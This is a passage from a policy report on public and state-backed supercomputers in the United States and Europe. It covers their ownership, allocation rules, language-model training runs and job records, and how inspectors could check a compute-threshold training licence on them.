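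The competition limits how much time one project gets. Frontier's 9,856 nodes provide about 86 million node-hours in a year without breakdowns. If 50 projects shared INCITE's 60 per cent equally, each would get about 1 million node-hours, which is 1.2 per cent of the total, or about four days on the whole machine. At the efficiency that Oak Ridge reached in its tests of very large language models, that would be enough for a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2 per cent of the common 10²⁶ threshold. Committees can give a favoured project several times the average, but a run near the threshold would take up most of the machine for most of a year, and dozens of other research groups would notice that they had lost their hours.

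Users of the open machines also have to disclose a good deal. INCITE publishes each project's title, lead scientist and awarded hours, and the teams file regular progress reports. Researchers who intend to publish their results pay nothing for the time. A company that wants to keep its results private can apply for proprietary use but has to pay the full cost. These rules exist to account for public money, so the reports cover hours and scientific results. An inspector could still use these records to check a licence, because the award sets a maximum number of node-hours and the laboratory logs how many the project used.

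However, every step of this process depends on the laboratory and the department following their own rules. If the government wanted to train a large model on Frontier, it could reserve the machine for itself and skip the competition. The allocation system makes such a run conspicuous as long as Frontier stays open, but El Capitan's users lost that kind of visibility in a single month.

### Training language models on the open machines

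In 2023, Oak Ridge's staff tested whether Frontier could train models as large as those leading companies were building, using models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The largest model does not fit on one node, because its parameters take up 2 terabytes when stored at 16 bits each, and the node's eight processors have half a terabyte of fast memory in total. Training needs several times more than those 2 terabytes, because the software must also store intermediate results and a running record of past adjustments.

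The team therefore had to divide the model among many nodes, which turned out to be the main difficulty. One method, tensor parallelism, splits each large multiplication among several processors, which must combine their partial results at every layer of the model before any of them can continue. The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have* reports that these exchanges caused long delays when they crossed between nodes. The team got the best results by using tensor parallelism only within each node and dividing the work between nodes with methods that need less frequent communication. For example, one group of nodes can handle the model's first layers and pass the results to the next group.

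Software was another obstacle. Developers had written most of the standard training programs for Nvidia's chips, but Frontier uses AMD's. The Oak Ridge team needed AMD's help to rebuild several missing pieces, including a library for mixed-precision arithmetic. The laboratory attributed a 30 per cent gain in throughput to one adapted component, which speeds up the step where a language model relates each word to the others.

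The team reached about 38 per cent of peak speed with the smallest model and 32 per cent with the largest. The trillion-parameter test used 3,072 GPUs. The team describes a node as having eight GPUs, which counts each half of an MI250X separately. If the 3,072 figure counts them the same way, the test used 384 nodes, about 4 per cent of Frontier's current total. These were short runs to measure speed, and nobody trained the trillion-parameter model to completion.

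In 2024 a team led from the University of Maryland ran larger tests, on 32,768 of Frontier's half-chips, more than 40 per cent of the machine. The team reached about 1.4 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, some 22 per cent of peak, so efficiency had fallen as the number of chips grew. Late that year, academic researchers in the United States and Germany used Frontier to fully train a smaller language model, with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The training took some 20 sessions of up to 12 hours each. Anyone reading Frontier's logs would have had to link those sessions to recognise a single training run.

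These results date from 2023 and 2024, and leading companies have since moved to much larger clusters of much faster chips. The results still show that Frontier can train language models, with a moderate loss of efficiency, and that its operators know how to do it. An inspector could not assume that a machine of this type is suitable only for simulation.

Argonne has its own family of science models, called AuroraGPT. When Intel and Argonne announced it in 2023, they spoke of up to a trillion parameters, but the versions Argonne staff have described since then have around 7 billion. Jamison (2026), in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*, reports that AuroraGPT is now available to researchers at several laboratories, alongside open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The service does inference, which means running finished models to answer questions, and it uses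 two other Argonne machines, Sophia and Metis, rather than Aurora. Because a laboratory can train a model on one machine and run it on another, an inspector who saw a model in use at Argonne would not know from that where it was trained.

### Commercial models on classified machines

The most capable AI models at the weapons laboratories came from companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier in the year and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

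In a more recent account, *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA head Williams (2026) describes how laboratory scientists used a commercial frontier model to design Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The laboratories had a licence to run the model with its safety restrictions adjusted for national security work, and loaded it onto classified computers with no connection to outside networks. Williams does not name the model. He says the design work used El Capitan and Venado, but not whether the model ran on both or El Capitan only ran the simulations. He is also promoting his agency's programme, so his claims about savings in time and cost need independent support. His statement that a company's model is running on the laboratories' classified machines is consistent with Los Alamos's earlier announcement.

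Running a finished model would not require a training licence. It would nevertheless complicate an inspection in at least three ways:

- Inference and training use the same chips, so a large AI workload on Venado would no longer be unusual enough to raise suspicion.
- The laboratories could train the company's model further on classified data. Such additional training usually takes far less computation than the original run, but a licence would have to specify whether the original compute counts towards the total.
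- The machine now contains a company's trade secrets as well as weapons data. The developer would want to keep a foreign inspector away from the model's parameters, and the NNSA would have a second reason to limit access.

The developer could not take over the role that cloud companies have in other licensing schemes. It can see how much customers use its model over the internet and can cut them off, but on a disconnected classified network it presumably sees only what the laboratory chooses to report.

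### The laboratories' worry about 64-bit chips

El Capitan can run both weapons simulations and AI because its chips are fast at 64-bit and low-precision arithmetic. The national laboratories can no longer count on new chips being fast at both. For *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026), Reuters visited Sandia, which runs secret simulations in New Mexico of, for instance, hypersonic weapons moving through the atmosphere. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's supercomputing team, told Reuters he was worried about the design of new chips and about getting enough of them. By some measures, Nvidia's coming Rubin chips are slower at 64-bit arithmetic than their predecessors. Chips are also in short supply because AI companies are buying so many of them.

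The chip companies dispute that they are abandoning science. Nvidia told Reuters that it still aims for a balanced chip that can handle both scientific programs and AI, and AMD is releasing a version of its chips for scientific computing. Sandia is nevertheless testing alternatives. James Laros, who oversees the testing programme, said that the laboratory had to keep its options open because its mission "is not optional". In May 2026 a system with chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, passed a set of general supercomputing tests. Sandia was to decide in the autumn whether to try the chips on problems closer to real weapons work.

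The choice also affects how much AI compute the government will own. If the weapons laboratories buy mainstream chips and accept weaker 64-bit performance, their classified machines will gain much more AI capacity, whether or not anyone intends to train models on them. If they buy specialised chips, those machines may become less useful for AI and so less of a concern under a training licence. The department could also buy separate machines for AI and for 64-bit work, and Oak Ridge's Lux is a step in that direction.

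But specialised chips could make the inventory harder to interpret. NextSilicon's chip is neither a GPU nor an ordinary processor, and it rearranges its circuits to suit each program while the program runs. Such a chip may have no fixed peak speed to convert into H100-equivalents, so an inspector might have to run a training program on it to measure its speed.

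## The Genesis Mission: laboratory machines paid for and shared with companies

The Energy Department paid for El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora and decides who uses them. For several of its next machines, it wants companies to pay much of the cost in return for part of the computing time. The new machines serve the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. According to Tom's Hardware, the order calls for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to particular tasks) trained on federal data, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department leads the mission with its 17 national laboratories. The mission had 297 projects after a year, its director, Darío Gil, said in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The laboratories call the new computers "SI" machines because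 the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", not because the hardware has any new capability.

The financing model is about a month older than the order. In Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), an Energy Department official said the department would host the computers, companies would provide the machines and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The official expected many such deals. The first was with AMD, for two machines at Oak Ridge called Lux and Discovery.

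### Lux at Oak Ridge

Lux opened to scientists on 16 November 2026. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips in more than 500 nodes. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) divides the machine's 64-bit peak by AMD's rating for one chip to get a more precise figure of about 4,030 chips, or 504 nodes of eight. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, Lux equals roughly 10,000 H100s, about the same as the government cloud in Abu Dhabi.

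The laboratory expects to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to Genesis projects, which AMD says include designing fusion power plants, modelling new materials and manufacturing, and forecasting river flow and temperature in the Tennessee Valley. Proprietary users can buy the other half at the department's standard rate for its research facilities, with a minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours per six-month period. That is enough to run 40 nodes continuously for the six months, or 400 nodes for 18 days.

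The two halves of the published total add up to about 80 per cent of what the machine could provide, since 504 nodes running without a break for a year would supply about 4.4 million node-hours. Maintenance and breakdowns presumably take up much of the rest, and Oak Ridge also reserves some nodes for permanent services. An inspector who had checked every hour sold and every hour awarded would still have to ask about the remaining fifth.

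### Who owns Lux, and who decides on AMD's half

It is unclear who owns Lux. Oak Ridge calls AMD a co-investor and says its own computing facility runs the machine on the department's behalf, as it did with earlier supercomputers. That would fit government ownership. The official told Reuters that the companies provide the machines, which would fit AMD keeping ownership, at least for a time. HPE, which built Lux, also contributed $37 million in kind, according to TechRadar. None of these accounts identifies the legal owner, so Lux is certainly state-backed compute and perhaps government-owned as well.

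Control over the paid half is a little clearer. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports the laboratory's statement that these hours will be available to AMD. Oak Ridge's description adds that AMD will use them for development and testing and will offer some to new public or private partners. So AMD seems to decide how much time to keep and whom to invite. Interested partners apply through Oak Ridge, which runs the accounts and the queue. It is not clear whether Oak Ridge could turn away a partner that AMD wanted, or on what grounds.

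The paid half could matter for a licence because it is large enough to approach the common threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It provides 1.75 million node-hours a year, or 14 million chip-hours. That allows about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, or half as much in 16-bit arithmetic. A customer would need the entire paid half to reach the threshold in a year, which is unlikely while AMD and others are using it. The minimum six-month purchase would allow about 10²⁵ FLOP. However, projects can last up to five years, so a customer with a fifth of the paid half could reach the threshold without ever running an unusually large job.

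### Argonne's 100,000 chips

The Department of Energy has much larger plans for Argonne. In October 2025, its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) presented two machines to be built there, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. It said construction of Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery in 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as in the planning stage and gives no delivery dates.

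In July, Argonne published a request for information, a formal call for ideas that comes before any contract. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory wants a centre with computing power on the scale of 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has agreed to supply chips as an "anchor partner". Most of the money is to come from outside the federal government, including at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months. That minimum is about ten times the cost of either El Capitan or Frontier, which cost about $600 million each.

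The centre is probably Solstice under another name, or a new plan for building it, because the site, chip supplier and number of chips are the same. A total for American government compute should therefore count them once unless Argonne says otherwise. But the partners may have changed. Oracle was part of the 2025 announcement, while Smith mentions only Nvidia as a committed partner and reports that Argonne still needs one or more companies to integrate the system or provide its infrastructure.

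Argonne also asked who might use, sponsor or reserve capacity. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) lists governance, user access and the method of allocating time among the questions on which the laboratory wanted advice. These terms would determine who holds the records, and they were still undecided a year after the first announcement.

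Responses were due on 21 August. One published reply came from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (2026), which represents 112 US research computing organisations. It wants an affordable tier for academics and students, including those at smaller universities, and a part in drafting the partnership terms. It also suggests that regional hubs could reserve time for groups of institutions that would struggle to negotiate alone, and that researchers could log in with their existing university accounts. Both ideas would make access easier, but they would also move some of the evidence about who used the machine from Argonne to a hub or a university. Anyone checking a licence who needed a user's identity might then have to request it from the hub or university.

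Argonne does not appear to have announced a financing partner or a contract between the deadline and mid-November. The closest thing to new money was an October promise by 11 companies to give the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, reported in FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) describes Nvidia's $1 billion share as a five-year commitment spread over universities, cloud companies and quantum computing. Even if all of it went to Argonne, it would cover a sixth of the first phase.

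Lilly also writes that Nvidia is supporting seven "additional" systems at Argonne and Los Alamos, but these may not be new. A year earlier the department had announced four Nvidia systems at the same two laboratories (Solstice, Equinox, Mission and Vision), and ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* lists three more for Argonne: Tara, Minerva and Janus.

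### The other machines on order

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia | Full system planned for late 2026 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia | Full deployment in 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia | Full deployment in 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | Delivery in 2028, operation in 2029 |

These dates may slip, as they did for Lux. AMD and the department expected Lux to be running within six months of October 2025, but it took thirteen months.

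Discovery is part of the same AMD deal as Lux. Its chips are a special version that combines AI features with those of traditional supercomputing chips, so Oak Ridge may avoid some of the trade-off that worries Sandia. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, is designing Mission and Vision with HPE and Nvidia, and that the agency's head presents the project as the kind of partnership Genesis calls for. Bennet doesn't mention any computing hours set aside for the companies.

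Doudna will serve more than 11,000 researchers at Berkeley's computing centre, which received a small early version from Dell in January 2026. Berkeley Lab calls that early system a public-private partnership too. The phrase seems to mean here that Dell and the laboratory test the equipment together, since Dell designed the system and the laboratory's staff operate it. An inspector would have to read each contract to learn whether a "partnership" gives a company computing time, a share in the hardware or only a sale.

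### Whose run is it, and who holds the records?

Suppose a start-up buys time on AMD's half of Lux and trains a model large enough to need a licence. Under a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, the developer applies for the licence, so the run would count as the start-up's, whoever owned the chips. Under a treaty, the United States would still have to answer to the other parties for the run, because it took place on American soil and in a government laboratory.

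The distinction would matter if the treaty exempted government computers, as some states might demand. If the exemption applied to machines, AMD's customers could train on Lux without a licence, and any company that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to co-finance a national laboratory. If it applied only to the government's own runs, inspectors could examine the paid half but not the Genesis half. But the two halves are shares of time on the same hardware. A paying user may run a job on nearly the whole machine, and the same chip could run fusion research in the morning and a customer's job in the afternoon. An inspector who read a single chip's activity log would probably see both kinds of work. Oak Ridge would have to separate the entries first, and the inspector would have to trust that it had done so correctly.

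As operators, Oak Ridge's staff would hold the job logs for both halves. The logs may be spread across more than one system, because Lux uses both Slurm, a scheduler like El Capitan's Flux, and Kubernetes, which is better suited to services that run continuously. Nodes move between the two as demand changes, so a complete record would have to include logs from both. AMD would presumably have its own agreements with the partners it brought in. Oracle might also hold relevant records. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) describes plans for Lux to use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, although AMD credited only itself, HPE and the laboratory in its statement at the opening.

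American officials could easily see the logs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF Policy Guides*, the rules of its computing facility, allow authorised investigators to examine a user's activity on a department computer without the user's consent, while the user has access and for three years afterwards. Each account belongs to one named person, who must reapply every year. Foreign inspectors have no such right, but the government could perhaps give it to them by authorising the inspection. The right to examine activity for three years does not guarantee that every log will be kept that long, so a treaty would need its own rule on keeping records.

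The paid half should be easier to check than an ordinary government machine in one respect, because AMD has a financial interest in getting its full share and its partners pay by the node-hour. If Oak Ridge left a customer's job out of the log, the log would not match the customer's bill, and if it secretly took hours from AMD for a government run, AMD would probably notice. Heim and colleagues value cloud billing data for much the same reason. The Genesis half lacks this protection, since AMD may know how many hours it has given up there without knowing how they were used.

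Mixed teams also make it harder to measure how much computation a model has used. FedScoop reports that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profit organisations in the 278 team awards that Genesis made in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk reports that teams usually own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. A company could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of paid time, and a joint team with a laboratory could then continue training it with another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the Genesis half. The model would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although neither account would reach 10²⁶. To catch this, Oak Ridge would have to add up each model's computation across both halves.

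The government can also buy computing from companies. Under the 2025 agreement, Oracle was to give the department's researchers immediate access to Nvidia chips, and some of the money pledged in October 2026 comes as credits for companies' computing services. If a laboratory trained a model on such a service, the company would hold the billing records and could in principle ask to see a licence, as in the domestic cloud schemes. But it might hesitate to cut off a government that was also its regulator and business partner.

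At Argonne, all of this is still open to negotiation. Investors who put $6 billion into a machine may well insist on owning it, and Argonne could end up providing the site for a company's computer and being one of its users. The shares would be far larger than on Lux. A company that reserved a tenth of the planned chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, at 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation. The department could require, as a condition of using the site, that the centre's operator keep job records for every tenant and show them to an authorised inspector. This requirement would be much easier to include in the first contract than to add after the investors and tenants had signed.

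## JUPITER and the European Union's shared supercomputers

European law already requires roughly the kind of record-keeping that the Energy Department could ask for at Argonne. The operators of the EU's shared supercomputers must arrange certified audits of the computing time that users receive. By 31 January each year, they must also report on that time to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with European governments. EuroHPC has procured twelve so far, according to its trade fair notice, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*. The largest in operation is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany.

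### Who owns a EuroHPC machine

EuroHPC has 37 participating states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*. Some, such as Norway, Serbia and Türkiye, are outside the EU. The EU is also a member, and the European Commission lists three associations as private members. The Commission and each state appoint one representative to the Governing Board, which decides on strategy, funding and purchases (EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* names each representative). Only the EU and the states that contribute to buying and running supercomputers can vote on those tasks.

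A 2021 regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets different terms for three kinds of machine:

| Kind of machine | Owner | EU's maximum share of the purchase cost | EU's maximum share of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (exascale or faster) | EuroHPC alone | 50% | 50% |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC and the host state or states | 35% | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC, alone or with companies | 35% | 35% |

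The EU receives computing hours in proportion to the money it puts in. If it paid 30 per cent of the cost of a mid-range machine hosted by three countries, it would own 30 per cent of the machine and award 30 per cent of the time, and the three countries would divide the rest. The industrial-grade category is for companies that need stricter confidentiality than scientists do. The Governing Board approved a call for tenders for an industrial-grade machine in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

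A computing centre in an EU member state operates each of these computers under a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. Starting five years after a high-end machine passes its acceptance test, EuroHPC may transfer it to the host centre or sell it, so a returning inspector might need a different owner's permission.

EuroHPC, JUPITER's owner, also has the privileges and immunities of an EU body, so a national authority generally needs permission from the EU's Court of Justice before it can seize EuroHPC's property. A German court order alone would therefore probably not be enough to remove JUPITER's hardware for examination, even though the machine is in Germany. A foreign inspector would want the agreement of both EuroHPC and Germany.

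Under the regulation, Commission staff, the EU's Court of Auditors and anyone else the Commission or EuroHPC authorises can already access EuroHPC's sites and the information they need for audits. The EU's anti-fraud office can also make on-the-spot checks. These powers are for protecting public money, so someone looking for an unlicensed training run would need a separate legal basis.

### JUPITER

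JUPITER has about 23,500 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each combines a general-purpose processor with an accelerator of the same generation and peak speed as the H100, so the machine has about 23,500 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Lux. In November 2025 it reached 1.000 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, becoming the first exascale system outside the United States on the TOP500 list (TOP500, *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*, 2025). It also came fourth on HPL-MxP, but LineShine had taken that place by the following June. JUPITER was still fifth on Linpack in November 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026).

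JUPITER's budget was about €500 million for the purchase and six years of operation. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of a research company owned by the same two German governments, operates the machine.

An inspector could benefit from the separation between JUPITER's operator, Jülich, which answers to German governments, and its owner, EuroHPC, which answers to a board on which dozens of states sit. At Oak Ridge, the operator depends on the owner for nearly all its income. If Jülich secretly trained a model for Germany on the EU's half of JUPITER, EuroHPC would lose hours it had paid for, as AMD would on Lux, and the yearly audit might reveal the missing hours. This protection is weaker for Germany's own half, as it is for the Genesis half of Lux.

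If it never broke down, JUPITER could supply about 206 million chip-hours a year. Half of these belong to the EU, and commercial users may buy up to a fifth of that half, or about 20 million chip-hours, at a market price. Germany distributes the other half through its own procedures, mainly those of the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an association of the country's three national centres.

A second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is due near Paris in 2027. France's atomic energy commission, which also designs the country's nuclear warheads, will operate it. Even if the machine does only open research, the commission may be more cautious about admitting inspectors than Jülich is.

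### Applying for time to train a model

A start-up in Lisbon may apply to train a language model on JUPITER because it is established in an EU country. Companies and researchers from countries associated with the EU's digital or research programmes may also apply, and the Governing Board can admit others in justified cases. AI start-ups have had their own route since 2024, when the EU amended the EuroHPC regulation to open the machines to them (European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

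For a first experiment, the company would use one of two quick routes. According to another EuroHPC JU notice, it could expect an answer within two working days for "Playground" access and within four for "Fast Lane". That leaves time for little more than checking that the applicant is eligible and the request is reasonable. These routes are for small jobs, and a large training run needs a full application.

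In that application the company would describe its model, training data and software, and say how many chip-hours it wants and on which machine. It would also have to convince the reviewers that its program can keep thousands of chips busy. Independent experts peer-review such proposals under rules the Governing Board sets. If the application succeeds, the company pays nothing, because the EU's share is free for small firms' own innovation work as well as for public researchers. A large company would pay unless the work belonged to an EU-funded research project or had won an EU quality label.

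A large application would therefore already contain much of what a licensing authority would want under a scheme like *Certified Safe*. The experts review applications for scientific and technical quality, not danger, but EuroHPC could add a licence number field to its form and refuse to release computing hours above the threshold without one.

EuroHPC publishes a list of awarded projects, and most users who get free time must follow open-science rules and share what they learn. Small companies doing private innovation are exempt, although they are the users most likely to build a commercial product. The Lisbon start-up could therefore keep its model and results to itself.

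Jülich's staff would see more than the public does. Their scheduler records which account ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long, so that they can count the hours against the right project. These records wouldn't necessarily show what the job was, and they would cover only one machine. The start-up could start training its model on JUPITER with EU hours, continue in a German project approved by the Gauss Centre, and finish in Finland. EuroHPC could add up its own awards, but it would have to ask the national allocation bodies for details of theirs.

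Some users don't go through peer review. The Governing Board can set special rules for projects that the EU considers strategic. In emergencies, and in cases that the EU considers essential for its security and defence, EuroHPC's executive director must grant the EU direct access if it asks. Jülich would still have to account for the hours used without peer review.

### The end of the civilian focus

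The 2021 regulation said that use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications", but it did not completely ban military work, because it already included the clause on security and defence. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) replaced the article containing that phrase with one that does not mention civilian applications, though the security and defence clause remains. The Council also added security to the list of needs that EuroHPC's technologies should meet.

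In December 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* also opened the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for much of EuroHPC's hardware, to projects with both civilian and military uses. The regulation's preamble describes the planned AI gigafactories as key infrastructure for AI in defence technologies. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, remains exclusively civilian, except for some start-up funding. That limit applies to the funded project, so the machine it runs on could also serve other users.

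A defence project could now apply for ordinary time on JUPITER more easily, although the machine's main purposes remain research and public-sector work. The United States runs its weapons simulations on El Capitan, a classified machine that a treaty could exempt or treat separately. On a shared European machine, a defence job might run for one night on nodes that also run a university's climate model, so an exemption for military computers would be as hard to apply to JUPITER as an exemption for government computers would be to Lux. If Jülich removed the defence entries from its logs, a foreign inspector would need another way to confirm that the missing entries did not include a large training run.

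### Language models trained on public machines

Researchers have trained many language models on Europe's public supercomputers. The developers of these four published enough detail for an outsider to estimate the size of the run:

| Model | Machine | Chips | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | Jean Zay, France | 384 Nvidia A100 | 0.37 trillion | about 4 × 10²³ |
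| EuroLLM, 22 billion | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 400 Nvidia H100 | about 4 trillion | about 5 × 10²³ |
| ALIA, 40 billion | MareNostrum 5, Spain | up to 2,048 Nvidia H100 | more than 9 trillion | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Alps, Switzerland | up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

The Apertus figure comes from its developers. The others are calculated with a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token. BLOOM, built by an international group of volunteers, took nearly four months to train in 2022. Larger runs may have taken place since JUPITER opened, but Apertus is the best documented of the large runs.

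Alps is a Swiss national machine and does not belong to EuroHPC, whose supercomputers must be in an EU country. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, a unit of the federal university ETH Zurich, runs it in Lugano. It has about 10,800 GH200 chips, and in November 2025 it ranked eighth on the TOP500 at 0.435 exaFLOP/s. ETH Zurich and its sister university in Lausanne led the Apertus project and released the model in September 2025, with the training code, instructions for rebuilding the training data, and saved versions from different stages of training.

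The published numbers can be used to practise a licence check. The team reports that training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million chip-hours, which is about two months on 4,096 chips and roughly 6 per cent of what Alps can supply in a year. At the chips' 16-bit peak speed, that many chip-hours would allow 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The team reports 6.7 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about 31 per cent, similar to what Oak Ridge's staff achieved in their tests with very large models.

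An inspector who had only the chip-hours, and cautiously assumed 8-bit arithmetic and perfect utilisation, would calculate a ceiling of about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than six times the reported total but less than half of the common 10²⁶ threshold. A reliable record of chip-hours would therefore be enough to show that a run of this size was below that threshold, without the inspector seeing the model or the data. The reported total is also below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

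Apertus was an easy case because its developers wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce their work. A version of the model saved halfway through the run can help confirm when the training happened and how far it had got, and an inspector could compare it with the computing centre's logs. A team with a commercial or military purpose would not have that reason to publish.

### AI factories and gigafactories

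EuroHPC bases its AI work at 19 "AI factories", computing centres that combine a supercomputer with advice and training for start-ups and researchers. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief for the Berlin think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, puts their size at up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. JUPITER is close to that maximum, but most of the others are much smaller, so multiplying 25,000 by 19 would overestimate the total.

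The Commission's next step is the AI gigafactory, a far larger site for training and running the most advanced models. In 2025 it planned five, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. The European Parliament wanted that scale in the law, and its *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) defined a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The definition in the Council's final text has no number, but the preamble mentions at least three to four times as many chips as the most powerful AI factories have.

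The Commission had planned to invite bids in the first quarter of 2026, according to European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). It did so on 30 July (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)), and by then the maximum was seven sites in two groups. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the required sizes as multiples of Europe's most powerful AI factory, which is probably JUPITER:

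| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips in phase one | As many as the largest AI factory | Twice as many |
| Chips in phase two | Three times as many | At least four times as many |
| Phase two if JUPITER is the standard | About 70,000 chips | About 94,000 chips |
| Maximum EU funding per project | €500 million | €1 billion |

On this reading, no project would have to install 100,000 chips. But the requirement counts the most advanced chips, and a new one is more powerful than an H100. If the winners bought chips equivalent to 2.5 H100s each, even the smaller sites would have the computing power of about 175,000 H100s. The original target would then be easy to meet, mainly because chips have improved.

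The call closed on 12 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027 and that they must start operating within 18 months of signing their contracts. In late 2026 the gigafactories are still only proposals, and the first would probably open in 2028.

### Who would pay for the gigafactories, and who would own them

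The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. The participating states must at least match that, so the public share is about a third if the EU pays its maximum and the states only match it. A consortium of companies and other investors covers the rest and all the running costs.

The call's figures are consistent with these rules. Four projects at €500 million each and three at €1 billion each come to €5 billion of EU money. The states' matching contributions bring the total to the advertised €10 billion, and at least €20 billion of private investment brings it to €30 billion. Only about €1 billion of this is committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. That equals the maximum EU funding for phase one of all seven projects.

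The law lets EuroHPC spend the EU's share in two ways. It can buy part of the hardware and own it for at least five years, or commit to buying computing time for at least five years without owning any hardware. The Brussels Times reports that EuroHPC and the states will jointly buy computing time from the winners, so the Commission seems to have chosen the second option. If so, the gigafactories would be state-backed but not government-owned, unless a public body in a consortium held the hardware. As state-backed compute, they would be in the same category as many of the "sovereign AI" projects in the CNAS index, though with more public oversight than most.

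Each site will have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund it, but this body has no general power to approve individual training runs. It must approve sensitive access agreements with entities from outside the EU, changes in who controls the site, and any major change in the site's purpose. The host must send EuroHPC a yearly audit report, but the law requires data only on the EU's own share of the time, about a sixth of the total. The states can set reporting duties for their share in separate agreements. The consortium would have roughly two-thirds of the hours, and a company could use them to train a model without appearing in the EU's report.

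EuroHPC has yet to sign the hosting agreements and could use them to close this gap. By law, the agreements must let the EU exercise "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" over a gigafactory to protect its own strategic interests and security. A duty to keep job logs for every user would arguably fall within this requirement. The duty would have to cover every location, because a gigafactory may consist of several linked sites, even in different countries.

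### Would anyone use them?

Sieker doubts that Europe has enough customers for such machines. He thinks the Commission blames Europe's lag in AI mainly on a shortage of computing power and pays too little attention to demand. By his count, 28 of the 36 models known by October 2025 to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training came from the United States and two from Europe, both made by the French company Mistral. American companies usually build a giant cluster for a particular AI developer that has committed to renting most of it for years. Mistral is the only European developer that might need a gigafactory on those terms, and it could hardly fill several.

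He thinks a gigafactory could more realistically serve many smaller customers, such as manufacturers, hospitals, start-ups and universities. They would need help with software and data as well as chips, and could go to a commercial cloud company instead. He wants bidders to show how much computing their customers expect to use and which customers have made commitments.

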